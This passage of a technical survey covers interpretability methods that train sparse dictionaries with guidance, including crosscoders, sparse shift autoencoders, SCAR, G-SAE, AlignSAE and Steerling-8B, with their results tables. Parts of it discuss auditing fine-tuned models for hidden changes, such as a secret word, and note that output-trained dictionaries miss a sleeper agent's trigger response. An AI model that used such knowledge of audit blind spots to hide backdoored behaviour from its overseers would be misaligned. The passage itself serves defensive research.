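Here uᵢ and vᵢ are latent i's directions in the original and altered models, and the sum covers only latents that are not set aside as shared. A small change in the model therefore has its own term in the loss, instead of contributing a tiny part of two large reconstruction errors. The team also chose text that amplified the change. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half and the altered model answer the rest, and ran every answer through both models. This text can reveal the behaviour even if nobody knows beforehand what it is. By default the team also included the fine-tuning data where they had it, but they report that leaving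 it out did not materially change the results.

They tested ten models, each with a known narrow change, such as a false belief about baking, a tendency to give risky financial advice, or a secret word to hint at without saying. For each model, they examined only the three latents whose directions were most skewed towards the altered version. They counted the method as successful if steering and the most activating passages connected one of these latents to the known change. It succeeded on all ten models, compared with six for a crosscoder with designated shared latents and at most five for plain BatchTopK crosscoders. To check for false alarms, they ran the method on two identical copies of a Llama model, and no latent stood out.

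The success criterion depends on knowing the answer, so a test without that knowledge is more informative about real audits. For each model, GPT-5.2 received five passages and two steered responses and had to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning without hints. Its scores were similar to the best reported for Activation Difference Lens, a method that needs no dictionary, on three of four kinds of change. Activation Difference Lens did better on the fourth, a preference for cats that the model had picked up from sequences of numbers. The dictionary took less effort in this comparison, because GPT-5.2 saw only a fixed set of results, whereas Activation Difference Lens lets an AI agent question the model repeatedly.

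### Learning from pairs of texts

A contrast can also come from a single model processing two texts, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". These differ in appearance, colour and texture but share a shape and an object. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train a dictionary on the difference between the two activations, δ = x₂ − x₁. Everything the texts share cancels out, leaving the dictionary to represent the differences with a few latents. Training minimises the error in reconstructing δ while keeping the average total strength of the latents below a fixed limit.

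The method's main attraction is a proof of identifiability. A method is identifiable if, given enough data, it must recover the true concepts, apart from their order and scale. Ordinary dictionaries have no such guarantee, as Korznikov's experiments with artificial data illustrate. The proof for paired texts assumes that:

- Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- The directions of the concepts that vary within pairs are linearly independent, so there can be no more of these concepts than the activation has numbers.
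- The differences between pairs cover every combination of directions these concepts span.
- For each concept, there are pairs in which it stays fixed, and between them these pairs vary all the others.
- The size of each change varies continuously.

Under the first three assumptions, a dictionary that perfectly reconstructs δ recovers the concepts up to a linear mixture. Sparsity removes the mixing because a latent that blends two concepts is active whenever either one changes. If the two sometimes change separately, the blended dictionary uses more latents on average than the true one. The proof also requires exactly one latent per varying concept and a sparsity limit equal to the true average number of changes.

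Some of these conditions are hard to meet. A switch from English to French is all or nothing, so it doesn't vary continuously. Nobody knows how many concepts vary in real text, and the team used as many latents as the activation had dimensions. They also limited the total strength of the latents instead of the number of active latents, which the proof uses but which is hard to optimise.

Their experiments used the last layer of Gemma-2-2B and scored how closely the latents matched labelled concepts, with 1 for a perfect match:

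| Pairs | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope dictionary | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The largest gain over the general dictionary is on simple word pairs with two correlated concepts, which is where pairs with separate changes should help most. On refusal, the gain is far smaller than the variation between runs, and a probe with access to the labels does much better. Joshi and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and don't claim that the method is generally better than ordinary dictionaries.

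The amount of guidance depends on how the prompts are paired. These experiments used existing sets of contrasting prompts, some built around behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy, so people had done much of the selection before training. Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers could instead pair prompts at random. That would remove the work of building pairs, but it would no longer direct the dictionary toward a particular behaviour. Either way, someone has to find the relevant latent afterwards, by comparing latents with labels or by steering with each one and reading the results.

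### Training on the model's output

A dictionary trained to reconstruct activations may spend latents on patterns that hardly affect what the model writes. In 2024, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the reconstruction error with the effect on the output. They ran the model on the dictionary's reconstruction and minimised

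loss = KL(ŷ, y) + sparsity penalty

where y is the model's normal distribution over next tokens and ŷ is its distribution with the reconstruction in place.

In GPT-2 small, an ordinary dictionary with 69 latents active per token raised the model's prediction error by 0.145. The output-trained dictionary raised it by 0.144 with only 28 active. But the activations in later layers were much further from the originals, so the model might have reached the same output through different computations. To discourage this, the team added a penalty for changing the activations in later layers. The resulting dictionary had 37 latents active per token and raised the error by 0.125. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as for an ordinary dictionary.

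Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of this cost was unnecessary. Karvonen trained dictionaries in the ordinary way and changed the loss only for the last 25 million tokens:

loss = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

The weight α is reset for each batch so that both terms count equally. This short fine-tuning reduced the increase in prediction error by 20–50%. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full output training at three of four sparsity levels and did worse at the sparsest. On SAEBench, results improved on some tests of how well latents match known concepts and worsened on others.

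A very small, rank-2 adjustment to the dictionary captured more than half of the benefit. Karvonen takes this as a sign that ordinary dictionaries share an easily corrected error. If so, much of the gain comes from slightly correcting existing latents, with few new concepts involved.

Training on outputs favours latents that matter to the model's outputs in general, and only the choice of text directs it toward a particular behaviour. Braun and colleagues define a latent's importance by how much of the model's behaviour it explains on the training text, and the loss is an average over that text. A sleeper agent's response to its trigger has no effect on the output when the trigger is absent, so learning that response doesn't lower the loss on ordinary text. Researchers could add prompts that contain the trigger, but they would have to know it already.

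Preserving the information an output depends on doesn't make that information easy to find in a dictionary. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains dictionaries so that simple linear predictions from the activations still work on the reconstructions, and one version gives more weight to a chosen task. The method's formal guarantee does not imply that a labelled concept will be concentrated in a few latents. A result from physics is more discouraging. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) trained two dictionaries purely on their effect on a model's estimate of direction. They contained 16 and 11 latents that changed the estimate when removed, but none matched any physical concept the researchers tested.

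### Predicting what the model will do

Researchers can also train latents to predict behaviour. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train an encoder that reduces each activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 16 active latents out of 32,768. A second copy of the model, with a small trainable addition, receives only these latents from a 16-token stretch of web text and predicts the next 16 tokens. The loss contains no reconstruction error. The latents were easier to describe than those of ordinary dictionaries when trained on fewer than 36 million tokens, but ordinary dictionaries that used 50 latents per token overtook them with more data.

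The second model then learns to answer questions about the first, such as what it infers about a user's job. But Huang and colleagues freeze the latents before this step, so training on the questions doesn't change the dictionary. The dictionary was trained to help predict web text, which is again a general criterion.

The most direct example from 2026 of training a dictionary with a loss for one specific outcome comes from image classification. In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) trained a dictionary to predict when models such as CLIP, which match images with text, would misclassify an image. They first trained its 49,152 latents to reconstruct activations. They then froze the latents and trained a small network to predict from the 300 strongest whether the model's answer was correct and, if not, which of three kinds of error it was. Finally, they trained the dictionary and the network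 together, adding the network's prediction error to the ordinary dictionary loss.

The labels describe the outcome for each image and don't assign a meaning to any latent. AlignSAE, a method for language models, also has a loss for predicting answers, but it ties labelled concepts to particular latents.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the system identified the outcome with 88.0% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for the best earlier method tested. Leaving out the joint training reduced accuracy more than leaving out the separate training of the network, so the extra loss made the latents more useful for prediction. Latents for the pictured class tended to weaken on misclassified images, while those for ambiguous or stylistic properties became stronger.

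## Tying labelled concepts to chosen latents

Several teams have reserved latents for labelled concepts in language model dictionaries, so that nobody has to search for these concepts after training. The reserved latents detect their concepts well, but it is less clear whether each concept appears only in its own latent, or whether the model itself represents the concept that way.

### Precedents in signal processing

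Researchers were training dictionaries with labels long before anyone applied them to language models. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2008), in *Supervised Dictionary Learning*, trained a dictionary for images together with a set of classifiers. They described each image x by a list of strengths α, most of them zero, over the items of a dictionary D. For an image of class i, they minimised

Cᵢ(α) + λ₀ ‖x − Dα‖² + λ₁ ‖α‖₁

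Cᵢ is a classification loss that is low when the classifier for class i scores higher than the others. The other terms are the reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. To classify a new image, the team computed this minimum for every class and chose the class with the lowest value. Training began with reconstruction and gradually put more weight on separating the classes, because separation is hard to optimise from a random start. *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2010) extended the approach to regression and to semi-supervised classification, in which only some examples have labels.

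In the 2008 method, labels influence the whole dictionary without tying any item to a particular class. Jiang, Lin and Davis's *Label Consistent K-SVD* gives each dictionary item a class label. It adds a penalty that encourages encoding images with items that share their label, and minimises this penalty together with the reconstruction and classification errors.

### Reserved and free latents

The recent methods for language models divide the dictionary into two groups. Each reserved latent belongs to one labelled concept, while the free latents, which are usually far more numerous, have no labels. Both contribute to the same reconstruction:

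x̂ = c + Σᵣ fᵣ(x) dᵣ + Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ

Here r runs over the reserved latents and j over the free ones. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a guidance loss that compares the strengths fᵣ with the labels. A further penalty, or a limit on the number of active latents such as TopK, enforces sparsity. Steerling-8B builds a similar division into a language model itself, but the dictionaries here leave the model unchanged.

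The guidance loss directly trains only the encoder, which determines when a reserved latent is active. The latent's decoder direction dᵣ is trained by the reconstruction error, which moves it towards whatever the other latents have failed to reproduce on tokens where the reserved latent is active. A reserved latent can therefore detect its concept accurately but be of little use for steering.

Most of the training text could be unlabelled, since the reconstruction error can be computed without labels. But the main experiments on language models used only small labelled datasets, so the free latents were trained on the same narrow text as the reserved ones.

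### SCAR: one latent for one concept

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *Scar*, reserved a single latent in a dictionary of 24,576. They trained this Sparse Conditioned Autoencoder (SCAR) on the output of the feed-forward module in one layer of Llama-3-8B. They used TopK to keep 2,048 latents on each token, then applied ReLU. This is unusually dense, since most dictionaries for language models have fewer than a few hundred latents active on a token.

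Let h₀ = e₀ · x + b₀ be the reserved latent's value before TopK and ReLU, and let y be the label, from 0 (concept absent) to 1 (present). The guidance loss is

−y ln σ(h₀) − (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(h₀)), where σ(h) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʰ)

This is the loss used in logistic regression, so the reserved latent's encoder is essentially a probe. Every token receives the label of its whole passage, so "the" counts as toxic in a toxic passage. The team expected such words to average out because they are just as common in harmless passages.

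The SCAR team trained separate dictionaries for toxicity, unsafe requests and Shakespearean style. For Shakespeare, the labels distinguished original lines from modern translations. In all three cases, the reserved latent's strength rose with the label. The toxicity latent also worked on ToxicChat, which the team had not used for training. In dictionaries trained on the same data without the guidance loss, even the most informative latent hardly changed with the concept, and for Shakespeare it changed in the wrong direction. A decision tree needed up to 98% fewer splits to identify a concept from SCAR's latents than from the unguided ones.

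To steer the model, Härle and colleagues multiplied h₀ by a chosen factor and replaced the feed-forward output with the dictionary's reconstruction. A factor of −100 reduced the toxicity of the model's continuations by about 15% on average and by up to 30% for highly toxic prompts, while scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. Steering with the unguided dictionary's best latent made the model repeat single characters, which the toxicity classifier rated as harmless.

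That classifier, Perspective API, also supplied the toxicity labels for training, so part of the improvement could be specific to it. Scores from a second classifier, Llama Guard, showed the same overall trend. Multiplying h₀ by −100 also tends to add the toxic direction on harmless tokens instead of removing it, because h₀ is usually negative there and the product is positive.

### G-SAE: many concepts at once

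The SCAR paper left open whether several latents could be labelled at the same time. A workshop paper, *Resilient Multi-Concept Steering in LLMs via Enhanced Sparse "Conditioned" Autoencoders*, extended the method to combinations of concepts, such as less toxicity with more Shakespearean style. The SCAR team extended the method further with the Guided Sparse Autoencoder (G-SAE), presented at NeurIPS in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025).

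G-SAE uses activations from the residual stream, and a sigmoid replaces ReLU, so the strength of an active latent lies between 0 and 1 and is directly comparable with a label. For m reserved latents, the guidance loss is the average over all the yes-or-no labels:

−(1/m) Σᵣ [ yᵣ ln fᵣ + (1 − yᵣ) ln(1 − fᵣ) ]

It has the same weight as the reconstruction error. The separate terms let a token have several concepts or none. The team again covered toxicity and Shakespeare, and added 24 kinds of private information, such as phone numbers and postcodes, with labels for individual words.

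In all 26 cases, the most informative latent was the one reserved for the concept. The reserved latents averaged 86% accuracy, compared with 70% for the best latent in an unguided dictionary trained on the same data. On average, a classifier needed 41 unguided latents to match the reserved one, but for usernames and telephone numbers it needed more than 750.

For steering, G-SAE no longer replaces the model's activation with a reconstruction. It rescales the reserved latent's decoder direction to the length of the activation, multiplies it by a steering factor, and adds the result. The factor of −0.4 that the team chose for toxicity therefore adds a vector 40% as long as the activation itself. They scored the continuations by averaging a concept classifier's rating with a language model's rating of grammar and coherence:

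| Method | Less toxicity | More Shakespeare | Both together | Fewer private details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| DiffVec | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Unguided dictionary | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| G-SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

DiffVec steers without a dictionary, using a difference between average activations computed like the refusal direction. G-SAE clearly beat it on Shakespearean style and privacy but not on the other tasks. DiffVec used only 20 to 192 examples, depending on the task, while G-SAE trained on the whole datasets.

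### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

A latent can predict a concept accurately even if dozens of others carry the same information. Härle and colleagues therefore devised the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS), which is high when one latent captures a concept and the others add little. ("Monosemantic" means having a single meaning.) They computed it with decision trees, which classify examples through a series of splits. Each split depends on whether one latent's strength is above a threshold.

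The score starts from a₀, the accuracy of the best single latent. They then removed that latent and measured a₁, the accuracy of the best one left. Finally, they let the tree use more and more latents and recorded its accuracy cᵢ at each of n steps. These give two partial scores:

local = 2 (a₀ − a₁)

global = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − a₀)

The local score is 1 if the best latent is perfect and the next one is no better than guessing, which gives an accuracy of 0.5 on balanced examples. The global score is 1 if further latents add nothing. The combined score is

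FMS = a₀ × (local + global) / 2

The paper's example is a public dictionary for Llama-3-8B, trained without labels. Its best latent has an accuracy of 0.75. Removing that latent lowers accuracy to 0.70, so the local score is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. Adding further latents raises accuracy by 0.21 on average, so the global score is 1 − 0.21 = 0.79. The combined score is 0.75 × (0.10 + 0.79) / 2, or about 0.33. The paper reports 0.34, which matches the average of the separate scores for Shakespeare, toxicity and privacy (0.37, 0.42 and 0.24). The figures differ slightly because the calculation above averages the components before multiplying them.

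G-SAE's average FMS was 0.52, compared with 0.27 for the unguided dictionaries. A low FMS can mean either that a concept is spread over many latents or that the dictionary has lost it. If no latent carries any information about a concept, a₀ is 0.5, the local score is 0, and the global score is 1 because further latents don't help. The combined score is then 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25, almost the same as the unguided dictionaries' average.

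The choice of baseline also affects the comparison:

| Dictionary | Toxicity | Shakespeare | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, trained on the labelled dataset | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Public, trained on 8.5 billion tokens | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| G-SAE, trained from scratch | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Public, then fine-tuned with labels | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

For toxicity, the public dictionary had a higher score than G-SAE without using any labels. Common concepts may therefore gain little from guidance once a dictionary has seen enough text. G-SAE's advantage was largest on private information, where the public dictionary was weakest. (A table in the main text presents the public dictionary's scores as those of guided pretraining, but the appendix makes clear that it was trained without labels.)

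Fine-tuning the public dictionary with the guidance loss improved its score on all three tasks. But its loss recovered, as measured by SAEBench, fell from 0.991 to about 0.977 for toxicity and Shakespeare, and to 0.897 for privacy. G-SAE dictionaries trained from scratch scored only 0.69 to 0.81. Unguided dictionaries trained on the same small datasets did no better overall, so the low scores are probably due mainly to the narrow training text rather than the labels.

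### AlignSAE: unlabelled training, then binding

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025; later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) do the two kinds of training in sequence, much as developers train a language model on broad text before tuning it. To test this, the team trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, to memorise invented biographies of 1,000 people and answer questions about them, each concerning one of six relations: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer or work city.

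The dictionary takes as input the activation at the last token of the question, just before the answer. It has 10,000 free latents and six reserved ones. The team trained it without labels for 100 passes through the data, then added three losses for the next 500 passes.

The binding loss ties each relation to its latent. It turns the reserved strengths into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct one:

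binding loss = −ln( exp(f_correct) / Σᵣ exp(fᵣ) )

Suppose three reserved latents have strengths of 2, 0.5 and 0.1, and the first is tied to the correct relation. The exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1.11, which add up to 10.14. The correct relation gets a probability of 7.39/10.14, or about 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.32. If the first strength rises to 4, the probability becomes 0.95 and the loss drops to 0.05.

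The binding loss depends only on the differences between strengths. Strengths of 12, 10.5 and 10.1 give the same loss, 0.32, as strengths of 2, 0.5 and 0.1, so the loss doesn't force the wrong latents to switch off. It also assumes that every input has exactly one of the relations. This suits a quiz about six facts, but ordinary text often contains none of the listed concepts, or several. G-SAE can handle both cases because it labels each concept separately.

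The decorrelation loss discourages free latents from varying together with reserved ones:

decorrelation loss = Σᵣ Σⱼ cov(fᵣ, fⱼ)²

The covariance of two latents is positive if they tend to be strong on the same inputs, negative if one tends to be strong when the other is weak, and zero if neither tendency exists.

For the answer-prediction loss, a small extra network for each relation predicts the first token of the answer from the strength of the correct reserved latent alone. This is difficult with a single number, since the dataset has 341 universities. In a reported run of the full method, the loss was 3.41, about what uniform guessing among 30 tokens would give. A loss this high suggests that the latent holds only limited information about the answer, although Yang and colleagues describe each reserved latent as predicting the actual answer.

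### Swapping one relation for another

At layer 6, the correct reserved latent was the most active one for every question with familiar wording. For two new phrasings of each question, it was the most active 91.2% of the time.

The team then tested whether the latents could change the model's answers. They asked about one relation, added the decoder direction for a second relation to the activation, and counted the swap as successful if the model answered correctly for the second relation and the same person. For example, after a question about someone's birth date, adding the university direction made the model name that person's university.

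The abstract reports 94.8% successful swaps, but the main results give 84.7% for the best layer and strength. The error analysis supports the lower figure, with 154 failures in about 1,000 attempts. Success also varied widely with strength, from 54% at a strength of 1 to 85% at 2 and 23% at 10.

The answer was still of the right type, such as a university but the wrong one, in 75% of the failures at strength 2 and 83% at strength 10. In one case, the model answered "Geography" when the person's major was physical therapy. Steering seems to change which kind of fact the model looks up, and steering too strongly interferes with finding the fact for that person.

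Yang and colleagues also left out each added loss in turn:

| Training | Correct latent, familiar wording | Correct latent, new wording | Successful swaps | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 100% | 91.2% | 84.7% | 2 |
| No binding loss | 16.7% | 16.7% | 5.3% | 0.1 |
| No decorrelation loss | 71.1% | 68.9% | 4.6% | 10 |
| No answer-prediction loss | 17.7% | 17.2% | 72.0% | 100 |

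With six relations, random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. Without decorrelation, the reserved latents still identified most relations but were almost useless for swaps, so a latent can detect a relation accurately without giving control over it.

In the last row, accuracy fell almost to chance even though the binding loss, which rewards picking the right latent, was still in place. The team does not explain this. One possible cause is that some reserved latents became inactive on every input early on, after which ReLU would pass no gradient back to them. However, 72% of swaps still worked at a very high strength, which counts against this explanation.

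The unlabelled first stage improved the dictionary but was not needed to bind labelled concepts to their reserved latents. Without it, reconstruction error was 61% higher and the free latents were much more redundant, but the correct reserved latent was the most active on 97.0% of held-out questions, compared with 95.4% with the first stage.

A harder task used two-step questions, such as "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?" It covered 20 relations among 60 people, and the dictionary had 100,000 free latents. The correct reserved latent was the most active at both steps every time, but only 7.86% of swaps succeeded. With an unguided dictionary, 1.5–2.7% succeeded, about the rate expected from picking one of the 60 names at random. Yang and colleagues suggest that changing one token's activation is not enough, because the model gathers information for the second step from many earlier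 tokens.

In another test, which used 91 relations from FB15K, a public database of facts, the correct latent was the most active for 98.7% of training questions and 75.7% of unfamiliar ones. The team does not report swaps for this larger set, so the evidence for control comes only from the two small artificial tasks.

### Does the model use the same concepts?

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one mapping comes from the training objective and doesn't necessarily reflect the model's structure. If someone merged birth dates and majors into one invented concept, the same losses would assign it a latent. That latent would probably detect the concept well, because a classifier that can tell six relations apart can usually recognise two of them grouped together.

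For the same reason, a dictionary trained with labels should match the labelled concepts better than an unguided one. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), dictionaries with labels for pairs such as "subject: actor" matched those concepts better than TopK dictionaries did. The paper calls this expected, since the TopK dictionaries had no information about which concepts to learn.

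AlignSAE's results do provide evidence about the model when the training objective stays the same and the activations change. The correct reserved latent was the most active on only 23.8% of questions at layer 0, compared with 100% at layer 6. Labels can't create information that an activation lacks, so the relation must become much easier to read from the activations between these layers.

The team made a similar comparison during GPT-2's training on the two-step task. Accuracy in picking the right latent at the first step rose from 38.4% at epoch 10 to 100% at epoch 40. The model's own accuracy on new questions improved later. This suggests that the model could distinguish the relations before it learned to combine them reliably.

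Successful swaps are stronger evidence, because they show that a direction affects the answer. But the model might still represent "university" with several directions and respond to a strong enough push along one of them. A stricter test would be to remove the reserved latent's contribution and check whether the model can still answer questions about universities. This would also show whether the free latents hold a second copy of the concept.

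### Leakage into free latents

Researchers call it leakage when information about a reserved concept also appears in the free latents. The shared reconstruction loss makes this easy. Suppose toxicity adds 3 units of a direction t to an activation. The reserved latent has a strength of 1 on toxic text and contributes 0.5t, and a free latent that is active on the same text contributes the other 2.5t. The reconstruction is perfect and the reserved latent detects toxicity perfectly, but switching that latent off removes only a sixth of what toxicity added to the activation.

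A sparsity limit discourages such duplicates because the free latent counts toward the number of latents that can be active on each token, leaving one fewer for other patterns. SCAR and G-SAE allow 2,048 active latents per token, so their limit probably discourages duplicates only weakly.

Leakage in G-SAE can be measured from the components of FMS. Since the local score is 2(a₀ − a₁), the accuracy of the best remaining latent is a₀ minus half the local score. This is 0.78 − 0.07 = 0.71 for toxicity and about 0.72 for Shakespeare and privacy. The best latents in the unguided dictionaries had accuracies of 0.69 to 0.71. Without the reserved latent, the rest of a G-SAE dictionary therefore detects the concept about as well as an unguided dictionary does, so guidance added a good detector without removing the concept from the other latents.

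Some of these traces are reasonable. In G-SAE's toxicity dictionary, the next best latent is active on a common swear word, and one of the most informative free latents in the Shakespeare dictionary is active on "shall". These narrower patterns should have their own latents, and removing those latents would make the dictionary worse. Reserved latents can also overlap. The latent for first names was weakly active on surnames, and vice versa.

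Whether leakage matters depends on the use. If the goal is only to detect toxicity, it doesn't matter what the free latents contain. Leakage is a serious problem for someone who wants to remove a concept, because most of the concept may remain. It also matters to anyone searching the free latents for new concepts, since some of them may be fragments of concepts that already have labels.

AlignSAE's decorrelation loss addresses the problem directly, and swaps collapse without it, which suggests that leakage was interfering with control. But the loss relies on covariance, which detects only linear relationships. Suppose two free latents, A and B, are each either on or off, all four combinations are equally common, and the concept is present when exactly one of them is on. The concept is then present half the time whether A is on or off, so its covariance with A is zero, and the same holds for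 B. The decorrelation loss would be zero, but a nonlinear classifier could recover the concept perfectly from A and B together, and the language model's later layers, which are also nonlinear, might do the same.

Covariance also depends on scale. If a free latent's activations shrink to a tenth and its decoder direction becomes ten times longer, the reconstruction stays the same, but the latent's contribution to the decorrelation loss drops to a hundredth of its previous value. Unless training fixes the length of the decoder directions, a low decorrelation loss may partly reflect smaller activations.

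Yang and colleagues' main measures of success are accuracy in picking the right latent and how concentrated a concept is. Both compare only the six reserved latents with one another, so they don't show how much leakage remains. A concept could score as fully concentrated in one of the six and still be present in many of the 10,000 free latents. Training a nonlinear classifier on the free latents alone would test for this.

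### Versions for image models

Researchers working on image models have combined labelled and unlabelled latents in other ways. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, first train a dictionary without labels on an image generator, then use labelled concepts such as "smiling" to find the existing latents that best produce them. CASL reserves no latents for labelled concepts, so it cannot add one that the dictionary missed. For smiling, their edits changed the target 4.5 times as much as other attributes on average, compared with 3.4 times for the best other method they tested. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) deletes the least interpretable and steerable latents from a trained dictionary, freezes the rest, and adds new ones for concepts that the user chooses. *Concept-SAE* (2025) trains supervised and free parts in stages to limit leakage. *Supervised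 sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) uses concepts that people define beforehand and trains without an encoder, on the prompt embeddings of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5.

### Seeded and fixed latents

Researchers could also use labels only before training. They would compute a direction for the concept, as in the experiments on refusal, initialize one latent with it, and then train the dictionary without labels. The latent might keep representing the concept, or it might drift towards a more common pattern that reduces the loss further.

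Holding the latent's direction fixed would prevent drift, but it would also preserve any mistake in the direction. For instance, if the toxic examples were shorter than the harmless ones, the direction would partly represent length, and training could not correct it. A fixed direction also would not prevent leakage, because free latents could still learn directions that overlap with it.

There seems to be no good published test of seeded or fixed latents on language model activations. The closest work is *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025), which places concepts such as "red" at chosen locations in an autoencoder's internal representation. It needs labels for fewer than 0.1% of examples per concept, which is encouraging for rare concepts. But it uses the labels throughout training, and its autoencoder learns its own representation of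 colours, whereas a dictionary has to describe what a language model has already learned.

Two experiments on adapting dictionaries give only indirect hints about seeding latents with labelled concepts, because neither started a latent that way. Drori found that fine-tuned latents stayed very close to their starting directions, which suggests that a seeded latent could stay near its concept through a short training run. Koriagin and colleagues got almost the same reconstruction whether new latents started as random directions or as copies of existing ones, so a good starting direction may not improve reconstruction. A direct test would train otherwise identical dictionaries with random, seeded and fixed latents, then compare how well each detects the concept and how much of the concept remains in the other latents.

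## A language model built from labelled and discovered concepts

AlignSAE gave each relation its own latent, but GPT-2 had already finished training, so nothing made the model itself represent the relations that way. Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable AI, has tried to address this by building labelled concepts into a language model from the start of training. Its release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), introduces an 8-billion-parameter model of the same name that splits every prediction into contributions from labelled concepts, concepts the model discovered during training, and a remainder. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the design most fully in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

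### How concepts enter a prediction

Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, like Dream-7B, and fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64. In an ordinary model, the activation x from the last layer goes straight to an output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Steerling-8B first splits x, which has 4,096 numbers, into three parts:

x = Σᵣ fᵣ dᵣ + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ + e

Here r indexes the 33,732 labelled concepts and j indexes the 101,196 discovered ones, three for each labelled concept. Two small networks compute the strengths fᵣ and fⱼ, each between 0 and 1, from x. The directions dᵣ and dⱼ are learned parameters of the model, and e is what the two sums leave out. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts are active on a token.

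The output layer is linear, so the score for a token y splits in the same way:

score(y) = Σᵣ fᵣ (dᵣ · w) + Σⱼ fⱼ (dⱼ · w) + e · w

where w is the output layer's list of weights for y. Suppose a concept for financial risk has a strength of 0.5, and the dot product of its direction with the weights for "diversify" is 2. The concept then adds exactly 1 to that token's score.

The leftover guarantees this exactness, because it makes the three parts add up to x whatever the concepts are. The output layer therefore receives the same vector it would have received without the concepts. A dictionary trained on the last activation of any other language model would also give contributions that add up exactly, if its error counted as a third part. Steerling-8B differs because the model and its concepts train together, under losses that push the leftover towards zero and the labelled concepts towards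 their labels.

Guide Labs first tried a stricter design with no leftover, so every prediction had to pass through the concepts. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes this design. The company later compared the two designs at 1.5 billion parameters. Without the leftover, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best of four sentence endings, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing scores 25%, so the stricter design lost nearly half of the model's advantage over chance, and Guide Labs kept the leftover.

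### The Atlas labels

Training on labelled concepts requires labels for over a trillion tokens, far more than people could write. Guide Labs produced them with an automated system called Atlas. It began with 6.6 million documents, cut into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 tokens for prose and 256 for mathematics and code. A language model from Mistral wrote 10–15 short tags for each chunk, covering its subject, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags, which Atlas grouped by meaning into 80,000 clusters. It then dropped the incoherent clusters, had the Mistral model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Nearly all the final labels describe content. About 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups, and 8 concern alignment. A smaller model, trained on the tagged chunks, then labelled all 11 billion chunks of the training text.

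Labels apply to chunks rather than whole documents because a long document may cover several unrelated subjects. Single tokens would be too short for many concepts, since an idea such as tenant–landlord law usually takes a phrase or a sentence to express.

The labels are also positive-only. The Mistral model listed the concepts it found in a chunk, and nobody checked the chunk against the tens of thousands of others. A passage about a lease dispute might have the label for tenant–landlord law but lack one for household budgeting, even though it discusses the tenant's finances. Ismail and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as unknown instead of as evidence that the concept is absent. They train the smaller labelling model with a loss designed for data that has positive examples but no confirmed negatives.

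Guide Labs had eight annotators rate possible names for 34 concepts from 1 to 5. The annotators saw the words most characteristic of each concept but didn't know who or what had written each name. Atlas names averaged 3.98, and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. Steerling-8B learned from labels on individual passages, which are less reliable than the names. A language model rated how clearly each predicted concept was present in new chunks, and the average was 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means weakly present and 3 means moderately present.

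### Four training losses

Training minimises the sum of four losses, with equal weights during the main run. The first is the usual error in predicting masked tokens.

The second compares the labelled concepts with the Atlas labels. Since a label doesn't identify the tokens that express the concept, the loss first combines the concept's strengths f₁, f₂ and so on across the chunk into a single probability that it appears at least once:

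P = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)(1 − f₃)…

It then applies the same loss as SCAR, with y = 1 if the chunk has the label and 0 if not:

concept loss = −y ln P − (1 − y) ln(1 − P)

If a concept has a strength of 0.9 on one token and 0 on the others, P is 0.9. The loss is 0.11 if the chunk has the label and 2.30 if it doesn't. As printed, the formula treats a concept with no label as absent, contrary to the rule Ismail and colleagues set out. If the training code doesn't mask those terms, training penalises the model for detecting a concept that is present but that Atlas didn't label.

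The third loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what remains of x after subtracting the directions of the concepts labelled as present. The fourth penalises covariance between the labelled and discovered parts. It is similar to AlignSAE's decorrelation loss between reserved and free latents, and both miss nonlinear leakage.

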